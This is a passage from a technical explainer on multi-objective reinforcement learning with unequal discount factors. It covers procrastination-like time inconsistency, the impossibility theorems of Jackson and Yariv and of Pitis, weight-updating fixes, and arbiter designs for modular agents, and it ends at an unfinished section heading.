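The argument works only if the smallest loss is greater than zero, which is certain only if the numbers of states and actions are finite. An agent that can divide its day between work and play in any proportion has infinitely many actions. Suppose that spending a share *x* of the day on play earns 0.5√x, so the first hour is the most enjoyable, and working for the rest of the day earns 0.3(1 − x). The best plan is to play for 69% of day 0, 21% of day 1, 7% of day 2 and 2% of day 3. The share keeps falling but never reaches zero, so the policy never becomes stationary, although stopping play after a few days would lose almost no reward. A replanning agent would play for 69% of every day, which is a milder form of procrastination than in Pitis's example.

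The rule also depends on each objective having one discount factor. Carmon found a counterexample showing that, without this condition, a more patient objective does not always win, even if its discount curve lies above the others. An agent starts downstairs and can either stay there or spend one step moving upstairs, from which it cannot return. Its more patient objective earns 6 per step downstairs, nothing during the move and 8 per step upstairs. The discount curve for this objective is the average of 0.75ᵗ and 0.25ᵗ. Staying and moving are both worth 24 at γ = 0.75, but staying is worth more at γ = 0.25, so this objective on its own favours staying.

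The agent's other objective has a discount curve of 0.25ᵗ and earns 100 per step upstairs and nothing downstairs. The optimal agent moves upstairs, no matter how late it decides. The more patient objective favours staying downstairs only because of the part of its curve that shrinks as 0.25ᵗ, the same rate as the other objective's curve, so waiting never gives it an advantage. To apply the original rule, one has to split the more patient objective into its two exponential parts and treat them as separate objectives.

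Carmon and Shwartz extend the theorem to a single reward whose discount curve is an infinite sum of exponentials, provided that one of them has the largest discount factor and the sum converges well enough. This excludes hyperbolic discounting, which is a mixture of exponentials with discount factors arbitrarily close to 1, so none of them is the largest.

### A discounted goal and a long-run average

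Some designers don't discount the long-term goal and instead use its long-run average, which is the average reward per step over an ever longer period. *A Weighted Markov Decision Process*, by Krass, Filar and Sinha (1992), studies an agent that maximises a weighted sum of a discounted reward and a long-run average. Discounting tends to neglect the future and averaging tends to neglect the present, so the weights let the decision maker balance the two. Such an agent may have no optimal policy.

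Changing the work objective in the Peril to a long-run average shows why. Working every day from some date on then gives an average of 0.3, however late that date is, because a finite number of days doesn't affect the average. Play is still worth 0.5 per day, discounted by 0.5.

| Days of play before the agent works for ever | Play (discounted) | Work (average) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.300 |
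| 1 | 0.500 | 0.3 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.3 | 1.050 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.3 | 1.269 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.3 | 1.299 |
| Never works | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |

Each extra day of play before starting work improves the plan, but playing for ever is worse than starting work after two days. The total can get as close to 1.3 as one likes but never reach it, because the agent would have to play every day to get the full 1.000 from play, and then it would have no work to average.

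This problem is harder than the original Peril, in which a best plan existed and an agent that could commit itself would carry it out. Here, even an agent that can commit itself has no best plan, so it has to settle for one that is good enough. If a shortfall of 0.001 is acceptable, it can play for ten days and then work.

*Weighted Markov Decision Processes with Perturbation* (Liu and Filar, 1995) describes a general way to find such a plan. The agent picks a date after which the remaining discounted rewards are too small to matter, and plans to follow the best policy for the long-run average from then on. It then works backwards from that date to find the best action at each earlier step. The resulting policy mostly serves the short-term goal early on and serves only the long-term goal after that date.

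Liu and Filar also restate Krass and colleagues' result that the agent can get as close as it likes to the best discounted value and the best long-run average at the same time, provided the best possible average is the same from every starting state. In the example, 1.3 is the best value for play plus the best value for work. The agent faces a trade-off only if some step is irreversible. If one day of play lost the agent its job for good, it would have to choose between 1.0 from playing for ever and 0.3 from working for ever.

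Randomising can partly replace keeping track of the date. Krass and colleagues found that a randomised stationary policy can do better than any deterministic one, and that a policy that changes over time can do better still. Suppose that starting work is permanent, so "not yet working" and "working" are separate states. A deterministic stationary policy either starts work at once, for a total of 0.30, or never does, for 1.00. If the agent instead has a 1% chance of starting work each day, it will almost certainly start at some point, and its expected total is 1.28. Playing for exactly ten days before starting work gives slightly more, 1.299.

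A replanning agent procrastinates more if it values work by its long-run average instead of discounting it. With a discount factor of 0.9 on work, the agent plays only if a day of play is worth more than the 0.3 it would get from a day of work. But a single day's work doesn't change a long-run average, so under that measure any pleasure from play is enough to make the agent put off work every day.

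Feinberg and Shwartz argue in *Mixed Criteria* that it is more natural to give the long-term goal a discount factor close to 1, and easier too, since finite problems then always have an optimal policy. A best plan does then exist, but when it starts work depends on how close to 1 the factor is. Multiplying the work objective by 1 − γ makes the comparison between factors fair, because working forever is then always worth 0.3. With this scaling, the best plan starts work after 5 days of play at γ = 0.9, 8 days at γ = 0.99 and 11 days at γ = 0.999. Each tenfold increase in the work objective's horizon delays work by about three days.

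## What the impossibility theorems prove and how agents can escape them

The Procrastinator's Peril comes from adding up two objectives. Two groups of theorems show that almost no other way of combining them avoids it if the agent uses the same rule every day. The agent can escape by letting the weights change over time, but its initial preferences then govern everything it does later.

### A couple who change their minds

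Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, describe a couple, Constantine and Patience, who make joint decisions by adding up how much each of them values an option. They enjoy everything equally, but Constantine has a daily discount factor of 0.5 and Patience has one of 0.8. If they can each have 10 units of enjoyment today or 15 tomorrow, they take the 10, because it is worth 10 + 10 = 20 and the 15 is worth 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5. If both options are delayed by a day, they prefer to wait for the 15, because the 10 is worth 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 and the 15 is worth 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35.

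Neither would reverse alone, because Constantine always prefers the 10 and Patience always prefers the 15. But an extra day's delay halves Constantine's stake in the choice and cuts Patience's by only a fifth, so Patience's preference counts for more when the options are further away. Jackson and Yariv call this kind of reversal present bias. They prove that every weighted sum is present-biased if the people share the same tastes and at least two people with positive weights have different discount factors.

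The couple could instead maximise the lower of their two values. They would then never reverse, but only because this rule amounts to doing whatever Constantine wants, since his value is never the higher of the two when all outcomes are positive.

### Jackson and Yariv's theorem

The theorem generalises this result from weighted sums to every sufficiently smooth way of combining people's values. When people with different discount factors share one stream of outcomes, any such method that is Pareto efficient and not dictatorial must be time-inconsistent. A method is Pareto efficient if the group prefers one stream to another whenever all its members do, and dictatorial if the group's ranking always matches one member's.

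The proof starts from a 1960 result by the economist Tjalling Koopmans. It implies that a group that is time-consistent in Jackson and Yariv's sense must rank streams as a single person with one discount factor would. The next step is to determine which discount factor the couple could use.

A factor above both of theirs, such as 0.9, would make the couple prefer 12 tomorrow to 10 today, although both of them prefer the 10. A factor between theirs fails less obviously. Suppose that they use the average, 0.65, and can make a change that gives them 41.25 more today, 130 less tomorrow and 100 more the day after. (These numbers are invented, but they follow Jackson and Yariv's method.)

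| | Discount factor | Value of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Constantine | 0.5 | 41.25 − 65 + 25 = +1.25 |
| Patience | 0.8 | 41.25 − 104 + 64 = +1.25 |
| The couple, using the average | 0.65 | 41.25 − 84.5 + 42.25 = −1 |

The couple would turn down a change that both of them want. Constantine wants it for the early gain and Patience for the late one, but someone with an intermediate discount factor minds the loss in the middle more than either of them does. Jackson and Yariv show how to construct such a change for any discount factor that no member of the group has. The couple must therefore use 0.5 or 0.8. If the members also have different tastes, then by a similar argument the group must adopt the tastes of the person whose discount factor it uses.

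The construction needs at least three dates. With only two dates, a couple with the same tastes could use the average without ever overruling a unanimous preference.

Voting does not help either. In this example, adapted from theirs, three people with discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1 vote on three streams:

| Stream | Value at 0 | Value at 0.5 | Value at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
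| B: 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| C: 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

B beats A by two votes to one, C beats B and A beats C. The most and the least patient voters can form a majority against the median voter, so the median voter's discount factor doesn't determine the outcome.

### Planners in the laboratory

Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, also tested how people decide on behalf of others. Sixty subjects chose between sets of payments to groups of three. Nobody had to wait for the money. Tokens of three colours stood for three dates, and a person with a discount factor of δ received one cent for each token of the first colour, δ cents for the second and δ² cents for the third. In the main sessions the subjects saw only the resulting payments. These were two of their choices:

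| Option | Person 1 (δ = 0.2) | Person 2 (δ = 0.9) | Person 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 at the first date | 105 | 105 | 80 | 290 |
| 160 at the second date | 32 | 144 | 80 | 256 |
| 105 at the second date | 21 | 95 | 80 | 196 |
| 160 at the third date | 6 | 130 | 80 | 216 |

The second pair of options is the first pair delayed by one date. Anyone who maximises the total takes the 105 in the first choice and the 160 in the second, and more than a third of the subjects did so. Across all pairs of this kind, three quarters of the subjects were present-biased and only one subject was time-consistent. Just under a third chose as if they cared only about the total, while the others also seemed to dislike inequality.

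The present bias was therefore probably not an arithmetic mistake, since adding up the payments correctly leads to the same choices. But the subjects made each choice only once. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, object that testing time consistency would require paying out the first date's outcome and then asking the planner to choose again. The experiment shows how people rank delayed options on one day, but not whether they would abandon a plan later. The same objection applies to the theorem's definition of time consistency.

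### Pitis's premises and Harsanyi's weighted sum

Jackson and Yariv's groups choose between fixed streams of outcomes. Pitis proved a similar theorem for reinforcement learning, in which outcomes are uncertain and actions change the state. It has five premises:

| Premise | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Expected-utility axioms | Each objective, and the agent as a whole, ranks uncertain futures by the average of some numerical value |
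| Dynamic consistency | If two plans start with the same action, the agent ranks them today as it will rank what remains of them tomorrow |
| Pareto indifference | If two futures are equally good for every objective, they are equally good overall |
| Unrestricted domain | The method of combining objectives works for any valid set of objectives, including conflicting ones with different discount factors |
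| Sensitivity | Every objective can make a difference to the overall ranking |

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's expected-utility axioms require that preferences form a consistent order, that mixing two options with the same third option does not reverse the preference between them, and that no option is infinitely better than another. Ranking by average value follows from these requirements and is not a separate assumption. Each objective must also be dynamically consistent on its own, as any objective with a fixed discount factor is.

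The weighted sum comes from a theorem the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. If the individual rankings and the overall ranking all satisfy the expected-utility axioms, and the overall ranking satisfies Pareto indifference, then the overall value is a weighted sum of the individual values, plus a constant.

By Pareto indifference, the overall value can depend only on the individual values. If a fair coin decides between two futures, each objective gets the average of its values in those futures, and by the axioms the overall value must also be the average of the two overall values. A function that always preserves averages in this way has a straight-line graph, so the overall value must be a weighted sum of the individual values plus a constant. Maximising the lowest value violates this requirement. It scores (10, 0) and (0, 10) at 0 each, but a coin toss between them gives (5, 5),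 which it scores at 5 instead of 0.

Harsanyi's theorem does not involve time. Each objective can have any discount factor, but its weight must be the same in every state the agent might start from.

### Why the discount factors must be equal

The impossibility appears when the weighted sum has to be dynamically consistent. Take two plans that start tomorrow, and let D₁ and D₂ be the differences in value between them on the first and second objectives, as measured tomorrow. If the agent takes the same action today under both plans, there are two ways to calculate the overall difference as measured today. Discounting each objective separately and then adding gives w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂. Adding first and then applying a single discount factor Γ gives Γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂). The weighted sum requires the first calculation and dynamic consistency requires the second, so the two results must be equal for every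 pair of plans.

If two plans are equally good for the first objective but not for the second, D₁ is zero and Γ must equal γ₂. Likewise, Γ must equal γ₁ if the plans are equally good for the second objective but not for the first. Both kinds of pair exist when the objectives conflict and the agent can randomise, so Γ must equal both γ₁ and γ₂. The theorem therefore allows only objectives with the same discount factor.

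The Peril contains pairs of both kinds. Here are three plans and their values on the day they start, with play discounted by 0.5 and work by 0.9:

| Plan | Play | Work | Total on the day it starts | Contribution to the total one day earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 50% chance of playing on the first day, then always work | 0.25 | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.690 |
| B: 90% chance of playing on the first day, then always work | 0.45 | 2.73 | 3.18 | 2.682 |
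| C: play on the second day only | 0.25 | 2.73 | 2.98 | 2.582 |

A and C differ only in the value of work, and a day's delay multiplies the gap between them by 0.9. B and C differ only in the value of play, and a day's delay multiplies the gap between them by 0.5. No single Γ can produce both factors. As a result, the agent prefers A to B the day before but B to A when the day arrives.

### Objections to the premises

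The expected-utility axioms are hard to accept for an agent that cares about fairness. If Alice and Bob have equal claims to their robot's only free hour, many people would rather toss a coin than give the hour to either of them outright. But an agent that follows the axioms and is indifferent between the two outcomes must also be indifferent between either outcome and the coin toss. Pitis acknowledges that these axioms and dynamic consistency have critics, but points out that standard reinforcement learning makes even stronger assumptions. Rejecting the axioms because of how they treat lotteries would not remove the underlying problem, since Jackson and Yariv reach their conclusion without using lotteries.

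Giving up the axiom against infinite differences offers a narrow way out. If an agent always puts work first, and uses play only to choose between plans that are equally good for work, its ranking is dynamically consistent and satisfies Pareto indifference. It breaks the axiom because no amount of play can make up for the smallest loss of work, and in the Peril the agent would never play.

Pareto indifference is a weak requirement. It even allows a negative weight, which Pitis thinks appropriate for a sociopath's preferences. But Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees about probabilities, and Desai, Critch and Russell noted in 2018 that it fails when they don't. For example, if Alice and Bob disagree about the odds, both may welcome a bet that only one of them can win. Pitis suggests evaluating everyone's preferences with the agent's own probabilities, which is reasonable if the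 agent is better informed than the people it serves.

The contradiction arises even with just two particular objectives if they have different discount factors, as the three plans for work and play show. In that case, a designer can't escape it by rejecting unrestricted domain on the grounds that the robot need not cope with every possible pair of objectives. The designer could instead hold that there is one correct discount factor and impose it on everyone, a possibility Pitis mentions and leaves open. This would remove the contradiction, but the robot would then disregard how patient Alice and Bob are.

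Dropping sensitivity leads back to dictatorship, because an agent with two objectives that gives one of them zero weight pursues only the other. The remaining condition is dynamic consistency, and the important question is whether the agent must use the same weights tomorrow as today.

### Giving up time invariance

Millner and Heal argue that Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency combines two other properties, time invariance and stationarity. Time invariance means using the same rule at every date. Stationarity, which here describes preferences and not policies, means that on a given day, delaying two options equally never changes which one is better. Any two of time consistency, time invariance and stationarity imply the third.

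Constantine and Patience's joint preferences aren't stationary, because on the first day they prefer 10 now to 15 tomorrow but 15 in two days to 10 tomorrow. They haven't yet abandoned a plan, and whether they do depends on the weights they use the next day. If they use equal weights again, they take the 10. If they instead multiply each person's weight by that person's discount factor, the 10 is worth 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 and the 15 is worth 15 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 13.35. These are the values they calculated the day before, so they wait for the 15 as planned.

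Millner and Heal prove that a weighted sum of the preferences of people with different discount factors is time-consistent exactly when each person's weight is multiplied by their own discount factor each period, and time-invariant exactly when the weights stay constant. The couple can therefore have either property but not both. If they are time-consistent, they will take 10 today over 15 tomorrow on the first day, but wait for the 15 when offered the same choice on the second.

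Jackson and Yariv's theorem still holds, but it shows only that a group using the same rule on every date must sometimes overturn its plans. They note that when people evaluate streams the same way in each period, their definition of consistency is close to the usual one, under which a consistent agent keeps to its plans.

Whether the weights should change depends on the case. Millner and Heal imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune. A planner gives them equal shares. Ten years later, impatient Ada has spent much more of hers than patient Bertha. A time-invariant planner who came back would treat their claims as equal and split the remaining money equally, taking some from Bertha to give to Ada. Millner and Heal think most people would find this unfair. A time-consistent planner would leave the shares alone. That planner's changing weights are equivalent to constant weights on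 each sister's lifetime enjoyment from the day of the inheritance onward, so the money Ada has already spent still counts.

Millner and Heal's other example is a country that discovers enough oil to last for generations. The citizens alive at each date decide how much to extract, and they disagree about how much future generations matter. Time invariance seems a more realistic description here, because earlier generations are no longer there to insist on their plans. Millner and Heal do not claim that it is also the right way to decide.

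They also cite a 2014 study of household spending by Adams and colleagues. The data clearly conflicted with a model in which households were both time-consistent and time-invariant, but gave considerable support to one in which the weights changed over time. This is better evidence about whether people keep to their plans than the laboratory choices are, because the households made repeated decisions.

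An agent whose objectives are all its own is more like the twins, because it has the same objectives at every date. A household robot that outlives its first owners is more like the country with oil.

### Updating the weights

Pitis arrives at the same rule for reinforcement learning. In his proof, the contradiction arises because the agent uses the weights w₁ and w₂ both today and tomorrow. If tomorrow's weights can be different, say v₁ and v₂, the two calculations agree whenever w₁γ₁ = Γv₁ and w₂γ₂ = Γv₂. This fixes the ratio of the new weights:

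v₂/v₁ = (w₂γ₂)/(w₁γ₁)

The agent therefore multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's own discount factor at every step. Moghimi and colleagues correct their multi-horizon agent with the same rule. In the Peril, both weights start at 1. After ten steps, play's weight is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, and work's is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Play then has about 0.3% of work's weight, so a day of play would have to earn 107 instead of 0.5 to match a day of work.

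The rewards are no longer Markovian in the original sense, because a day of play in the same state adds less to the total after ten days than at the start. In general, an agent whose rewards depend on history might have to remember everything it has done, and a choice of two actions each day gives 1,024 possible histories after ten days. Pitis's agent needs to store only one extra number for each objective, the factor by which that objective's weight has changed. Including these numbers in the state makes the rewards Markovian again.

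If the discount factors are fixed, a clock works as well as Pitis's stored numbers, as in Carmon's method of making the date part of the state. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) describes an agent that serves Alice, whose discount factor is 2/3, and Bob, whose factor is 1/3. Both receive the same rewards, but the number of steps the agent should wait in one state before moving to another depends on their discount factors. Pitis's stored numbers are more useful when the discount factor itself depends on the state or action. If play had a discount factor of 0.5 after a day at home and 0.8 after a day of travel, the agent would need to know how many days it had spent travelling, which a clock doesn't record.

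The most patient party also prevails in the long run when people can divide a shared income between them, according to *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Pakhnin, 2021). In every Pareto optimal plan that gives everyone some weight, the consumption of all but the most patient eventually shrinks towards zero, however small the difference in patience. In a market, this would happen because impatient people borrow to consume more now and have to repay later. They may end up unhappy with the outcome, even though it is what they wanted at the start.

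### What the rule leaves open

The rule determines how the weights change relative to each other, but not their overall size or the agent's own discount factor Γ. A larger Γ goes with smaller weights. Pitis mentions several options, such as using the highest individual discount factor as Γ, which is 0.9 in the Peril, or rescaling the weights so that they always add up to 1. Alcalá (2016), in *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, takes the second approach and shows that the group's discount factor is then the weighted average of its members' factors. In the Peril, this average would be 0.70 on day 0 and 0.76 on day 1, and then approach 0.9.

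None of these options changes the agent's plan, because the size of the weights and Γ cancel out. But the choice does matter for comparing how well off the agent is at different dates or after different histories. Pitis considers the choice of Γ a normative question and warns against accepting an answer just because it seems to work.

The starting weights are also unsettled. Harsanyi's theorem shows that a rational agent must have some weights, but it doesn't determine how much Alice's wishes should count relative to Bob's.

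### Rule by the first period

The drawback of this solution is that the preferences of day 0 determine everything, which economists call a first-period dictatorship. This is harmless if the objectives never change and nobody else has a claim on what the agent does, but Pitis argues that the present generation should not have to carry out its ancestors' preferences.

One alternative is to treat the agent at each date as a separate generation and take a weighted sum over all of them. But if every generation has a positive weight and the total is finite, the weights of later generations must become tiny. If the possible values are also bounded, some finite number of early generations in effect decides for everyone. Pitis thinks this is not much better than letting the first generation decide alone.

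Another option is to ignore dates and choose the stationary policy that is best on average over all steps. In the Peril, that policy is to work every day, although playing only on day 0 would make the first agent better off without harming the later ones. Economists have proved that this conflict is general, since with infinitely many generations, no ranking can both treat them all equally and always favour a change that helps some and harms none.

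### N-step commitment and historical discounting

Pitis proposes two compromises that rely on how little the agent on day 0 cares about the distant future. If the agent plays once and then works for 30 days, it has collected 3.09 by the day 0 ranking. Whatever happens next, that is more than the 3.00 from the best stationary policy.

The first compromise, N-step commitment, resets the weights to their starting values every N steps. An agent with N = 1 is the replanning agent, and one that never resets is the committed agent. In the Peril, an agent with N = 30 plays once every 30 days. On day 0 this is worth 3.19, almost as much as the best plan.

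The second, historical discounting, replaces the sudden reset with a gradual one. At each step, the agent first updates the old weights as before, then mixes them with fresh ones:

new weight = η × (old weight × γᵢ/Γ) + (1 − η) × fresh weight

The number η, between 0 and 1, determines how much the past counts. With η = 1 the agent is committed, and with η = 0 it replans from scratch. For systems that allocate resources among several agents, *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) similarly suggests that a society might want to discount past outcomes, or count only recent ones, so that an allocation made ten years ago has no effect on today's decisions.

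The undetermined discount factor Γ now affects the weights. With η = 0.95 and Γ = 0.9, play's weight in the Peril starts equal to work's, then falls to about 11% of it and stays there. With Γ = 1, it settles at about 28%. The agent works every day after the first in both cases, but a more valuable kind of play could change its choice in one case and not the other.

Pitis illustrates historical discounting with an agent whose preferences change. Over the first ten steps it gradually stops valuing play as in the Peril and starts to value occasional play. The new objective has a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards a day of play with 0.5 only if the agent hasn't played in the previous nine steps. These are some of his results:

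| η | What the agent does | Value by the day 0 ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.50 | Plays for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.90 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works for ever | 3.200 |

The table shows only the value to the agent on day 0, which loses almost nothing with η = 0.98. Later agents eventually get the occasional play they want, but they have to wait for it. By day 10 the preferences have changed completely, and an agent free to follow them would play at once and every ten steps after that, for a value of 3.31 by its own ranking. With η = 0.98 it has to wait until day 51 and gets only 3.00, while with η = 0.90 it waits until day 15 and gets 3.18. Raising η from 0.90 to 0.98 therefore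 gives the agent on day 0 another 0.09 and lowers the value for the agent on day 10 by about 0.18.

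## Choosing one action when each objective has its own module

An agent with several objectives can still take only one action at a time. Many designs give each objective its own module, a part of the agent that learns the value of every available action for that objective alone. At each step, the modules send their values to an arbiter, which picks one action. Most arbiters apply the same rule at every step, so they are vulnerable to the Procrastinator's Peril, and each rule also has its own failures.

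Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, explain the appeal of modules with a simulated rabbit that has to find food and avoid a wolf on a grid of 25 squares. A single learner needs the positions of the rabbit, the wolf and the food, which gives it 25³ = 15,625 states to learn about. A food module needs only the positions of the rabbit and the food, and a wolf module only those of the rabbit and the wolf, so each has 25² = 625 states. After every step, each module updates its values using the agent's action, the new state and its own reward.

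### Adding up the values

The simplest arbiter adds up the modules' values for each action and picks the action with the highest total. Russell and Zimdars (2003) proposed this design in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. If all modules use the same discount factor, the sum of their values is the value of a single combined reward, and the agent can do as well as a single learner.

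For this to work, each module must learn the value of what the whole agent will do next, and not of what the agent would do if that module were in charge. Suppose that a robot can turn left, which earns 1 for objective A, or right, which earns 1 for objective B. Either turn ends the task. The robot can also wait, which earns nothing, and both objectives have a discount factor of 0.9. The middle columns show what the modules report if each assumes that it will decide the next action:

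| Action | Module A | Module B | Sum | Sum if both modules predict the agent's real behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | At most 0.9 |

Suppose a robot's module A values waiting at 0.9 on the assumption that the robot will turn left next, and module B also values waiting at 0.9, but on the assumption that it will turn right. The robot cannot turn both ways, but the arbiter adds the two values, so the robot waits for ever. In *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023) call this mistake the "illusion of control", a term they take from Russell and Zimdars.

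Modules make this mistake if they use Q-learning but not if they use Sarsa, a form of temporal-difference learning that uses the action the agent actually takes next. Russell and Zimdars report that summing the modules' values gives a globally optimal policy with Sarsa and a worse one with Q-learning.

Sums also depend on the scale of the rewards. If one programmer writes a food module and another writes a wolf module with rewards several times larger, the rabbit will avoid the wolf and hardly eat. In *Modular Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning with Decision Values*, Tajmajer (2017) therefore rescales each module's values at every step so that the module's worst action scores 0 and its best scores 1.

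Rescaling removes the arbitrary units, but it also removes information about how much the choice of action affects each objective. If the floor is equally dirty everywhere, a cleaning robot's direction hardly matters for cleaning, but after rescaling the best direction still scores 1 and the worst 0. The cleaning module then has as much influence as a collision module when the robot is about to hit a wall. In an example from Tajmajer, one module scores left, straight on and right as 0, 0.6 and 1, and the other scores them as 1, 0.5 and 0. Straight on has the highest total, 1.1 compared with 1 for either turn, so the robot drives into the wall.

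Tajmajer's remedy gives each module a second output that estimates how much reward or punishment is nearby, and uses this estimate to weight the module's scores. The collision module, for example, gets a higher weight near a wall. This makes sense for collisions, but it favours whichever objective is close to a reward or punishment, so a student using this method would give studying a low weight while the exam was months away.

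### Letting the module with most to lose decide

In Mark Humphrys's W-learning, a single module chooses the agent's action at each step. Each module estimates how much its objective would lose if the agent took another module's preferred action instead of its own, and the module with the largest estimated loss chooses. For example, a rabbit might have one module for finding food and another for avoiding a wolf. The food module usually has the larger estimated loss when the wolf is far away, so it chooses where the rabbit goes, but the wolf module takes over when the wolf is on the next square.

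W-learning needs no separate estimate of urgency, because a module with little at stake loses little from not getting its top action. But the agent always takes some module's top action, so it can miss a good compromise. Suppose three actions are worth 10, 9 and 0 to one objective and 0, 9 and 10 to another. An agent that adds the values takes the second action, which gives each objective 1 less than its maximum. Under W-learning, each module would lose 10 if the other's top action were taken, so the agent takes the first or third action and one objective gets nothing.

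A single module can also override many others. If one module would lose 0.5 when its action is not chosen, and three others would lose 0.4 each, the arbiter chooses the first module's action, although the other three then lose 1.2 in total. Because the arbiter compares losses between modules, multiplying one module's rewards by ten still gives that module more control.

### Strict priority and thresholds

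A designer may want one objective to take priority regardless of the others. Adding up values cannot guarantee this because, as Rietz and colleagues point out, a low-priority objective with large enough rewards can still outweigh a high-priority one. Their arbiter instead finds the best available value for each high-priority objective and rejects every action that falls short of it by more than a tolerance, ε. The lowest-priority objective then guides the choice among the remaining actions.

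With a tolerance of zero, the lower objectives matter only when several actions are exactly equally good for the higher ones, which is rare when values are learned estimates. A larger tolerance gives the lower objectives more influence, but it applies in every state, so the losses to the higher objectives can accumulate. An agent that gives up ε at each step loses up to ε/(1 − γ) in total, which is 10ε at γ = 0.9 and 100ε at γ = 0.99. Limiting the total loss for a long-horizon objective therefore requires a much smaller tolerance at each step.

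Another approach gives an objective priority only until it reaches a set level. For example, a robot might prioritise charging when its battery is below 30% and ignore it above that. *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2022) discusses a version by Vamplew and colleagues that puts safety first up to a threshold and then maximises performance. The agent could balance safety and performance, but during learning it sometimes stopped doing anything useful when the risk of breaching the threshold was too high. The designer also has to know the right threshold in advance.

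### Protecting the worst-served objective

A maximin arbiter looks at each action's lowest value across all objectives and picks the action for which this is highest. It ignores every other value, so it would reject a huge gain for one objective to avoid a tiny loss for the worst-off one. Smith and colleagues propose softer versions, which transform each objective's value and then add up the results. They call their most successful transformation SFELLA, short for split-function exp-log loss aversion:

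f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is positive, and 1 − e⁻ˣ otherwise

Each additional unit of gain adds less to the score than the one before, while each additional unit of loss subtracts more. A gain of 3 adds 1.39 to the score, but a loss of 3 subtracts 19.1. The transformation also favours balanced gains. Values of (4, 4) score 3.22 and values of (10, 0) score 2.40, so the agent would choose the balanced policy, which no weighted sum selects.

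Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, an earlier workshop paper, compared SFELLA with Vamplew and colleagues' threshold rule in four small grid worlds. Each had one reward for performance and another for avoiding damage. In one world the agent carried bottles that could fall and break, and in another it had to push a box out of its way without trapping it in a corner. All the agents eventually learned the tasks about equally well, so the comparison concerns their average score while learning. These are some of the results for the breakable bottles:

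| Change to the rewards | SFELLA | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.57 | 2.55 |
| Performance reward × 100 | 5.38 | 2.04 |
| Damage penalty × 100 | −4.33 | −0.21 |
| Damage penalty × 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.67 |

SFELLA performed well when the performance reward changed, but not when the damage penalty changed by a large amount. With the original rewards, its lead in the other worlds was small or absent. It scored 11.06 against 10.91 in the box-pushing world, and 4.31 against 4.51 in a world where the agent had to close doors behind it. The experiments therefore suggest that SFELLA learns faster in some tasks, but the designer still has to find a suitable scale.

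More objectives also bring a risk of paralysis. With dozens of them, almost any action makes something worse, so doing nothing may always score best for a maximin agent. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agent ask a person for help when it has no other usable plan and the transformed values rule out an action that a plain sum would have chosen.

### The average outcome and the average score

Rules like these use a nonlinear function *u* to turn several values into one score, so it matters whether the agent averages over chance before or after applying the function. If R is the list of total discounted rewards, one for each objective, there are two criteria:

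- scalarised expected return (SER): u(E[R]), the score of the average outcome
- expected scalarised return (ESR): E[u(R)], the average score of the outcomes

For a weighted sum the two are equal. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, illustrate a case where a weighted sum will not do, with a robot taxi that has three time steps left before it must recharge. It starts in neighbourhood A and can give three rides there, drive to neighbourhood B and give two rides there, or give one ride in each. Suppose its score is the square root of the product of the two numbers of rides, which rewards balance:

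| Policy | Rides in A and B | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ride in each neighbourhood | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a coin between A only and B only | (3, 0) or (0, 2) | 1.22 | 0 |

The coin toss looks better under SER because it averages 1.5 rides in A and 1 in B, but on any given day one neighbourhood gets no rides. Chouaki and colleagues recommend ESR when a policy runs only once, as with a rescue robot or government spending that cannot be recovered.

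ESR is hard to combine with separate modules. If each module outputs only an average, the agent can't distinguish a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) from a certain (5, 5), because both modules output 5 in either case. Chouaki and colleagues' agent instead learns the joint probability of every combination of outcomes. With 51 possible totals for each objective, there are 2,601 combinations for two objectives and 132,651 for three.

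An ESR agent also has to remember what it has already collected. In an example from Peng and colleagues, the score is the product of two objectives' totals, and the agent can earn either (1, 1) or (10, 0) from now on. If it has collected nothing so far, (1, 1) is better because it scores 1 and (10, 0) scores 0. But if it has already collected (0, 10), the totals would be (1, 11) and (10, 10), so the first option scores 11 and the second scores 100.

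The soft maximin agents in the workshop paper transform Q-values, which are averages of future reward. This makes the agents closer to SER, and they ignore reward already received. Averaging before transforming also weakens the protection against losses. For example, a one-in-ten chance of losing 10 has an average of −1, which SFELLA scores at −1.7. If the agent transformed each outcome before averaging, the same risk would score about −2,200.

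Whether an agent takes past rewards into account also affects its consistency over time. An agent that maximises ESR over its whole existence, with discounting measured from the start, is a committed agent. An agent that applies *u* only to future rewards, and restarts discounting at each step, is a replanning agent and can abandon its plans.

### What unequal horizons add

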